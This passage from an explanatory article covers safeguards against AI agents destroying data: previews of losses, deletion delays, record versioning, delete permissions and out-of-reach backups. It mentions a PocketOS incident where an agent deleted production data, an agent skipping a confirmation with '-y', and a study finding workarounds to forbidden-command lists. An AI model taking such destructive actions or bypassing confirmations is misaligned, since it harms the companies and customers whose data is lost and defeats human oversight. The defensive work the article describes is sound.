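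Zhou and Zhang suggest further reducing the number of requests by reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and by grouping calls that carry out one decision. They also suggest that the request show what additional access the agent would get and whether a less intrusive option exists.

A preview helps the reviewer by listing a command's effects before they happen. With Prisma's older option for accepting data loss, the user accepted whatever the command turned out to destroy. In the new version, the user accepts a specific list of losses, such as one column and one table. An unattended agent can still accept the list by adding `-y` to the command, so a company that wants a person to decide has to enforce that separately.

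The preview also has to be clear to the person reading it. Someone who sees only "delete volume 3d2c42fb" can't tell whether the volume holds test data or every booking a company has. The request should include the environment, the number of records and the time of the last change, supplied by the hosting service rather than the agent.

### Getting the data back

Some mistakes will get past every check, so the retailer also needs ways to undo them. The simplest is to delay deletion. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the interface the agent had used, and now delays the deletion of backups too.

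A delay works only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an agent deletes a little-used table on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours will end on Sunday afternoon. The agent also mustn't have permission to shorten the delay or empty the trash. The retailer can't delay every deletion indefinitely, because some customers will ask it to erase their data.

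Overwriting data can destroy as much as deleting it. An agent that sets every customer's delivery address to the same street hasn't deleted any records, so neither delaying deletions nor requiring a separate right to delete will help. The retailer needs to keep earlier versions of its records. Some experimental systems for coding agents do this automatically. One that Rashidi describes groups an agent's actions into reversible units, and it reversed all of them in its developers' own tests. But such a system can restore only what is inside it, such as files, so it can't undo a payment or an email.

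Withholding permission to delete data works better than listing forbidden commands, because the same deletion can be written in many ways. A database account with no right to delete tables can't delete them, however the command is worded. Rashidi reports on a tool that uses a language model to look for ways around lists of forbidden commands, then tests them in a sandbox. Of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% had gaps, depending on the type of workaround.

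Backups are the last resort and should be out of the agent's reach. The retailer can store them under a different account, with a credential that the agent's machine never holds. It also needs to make them often, because a company that restores last night's backup loses at most a day's work, while PocketOS initially faced a gap of three months. Madden's team plans a service that would test each migration on a copy of the database, make a backup just before the real migration, and then run it, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs the key to the production database.

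Even a perfect backup restores only the retailer's own records. After PocketOS restored its old database, its newest customers were missing from it, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The retailer could have a worse problem. If it restores last night's records, they won't include this morning's refunds, so the total refunded for order 4711 returns to zero and the support agent can refund the lamp again. Before it lets any agent make refunds, the retailer has to compare the restored records with the payment company's and enter every missing refund.
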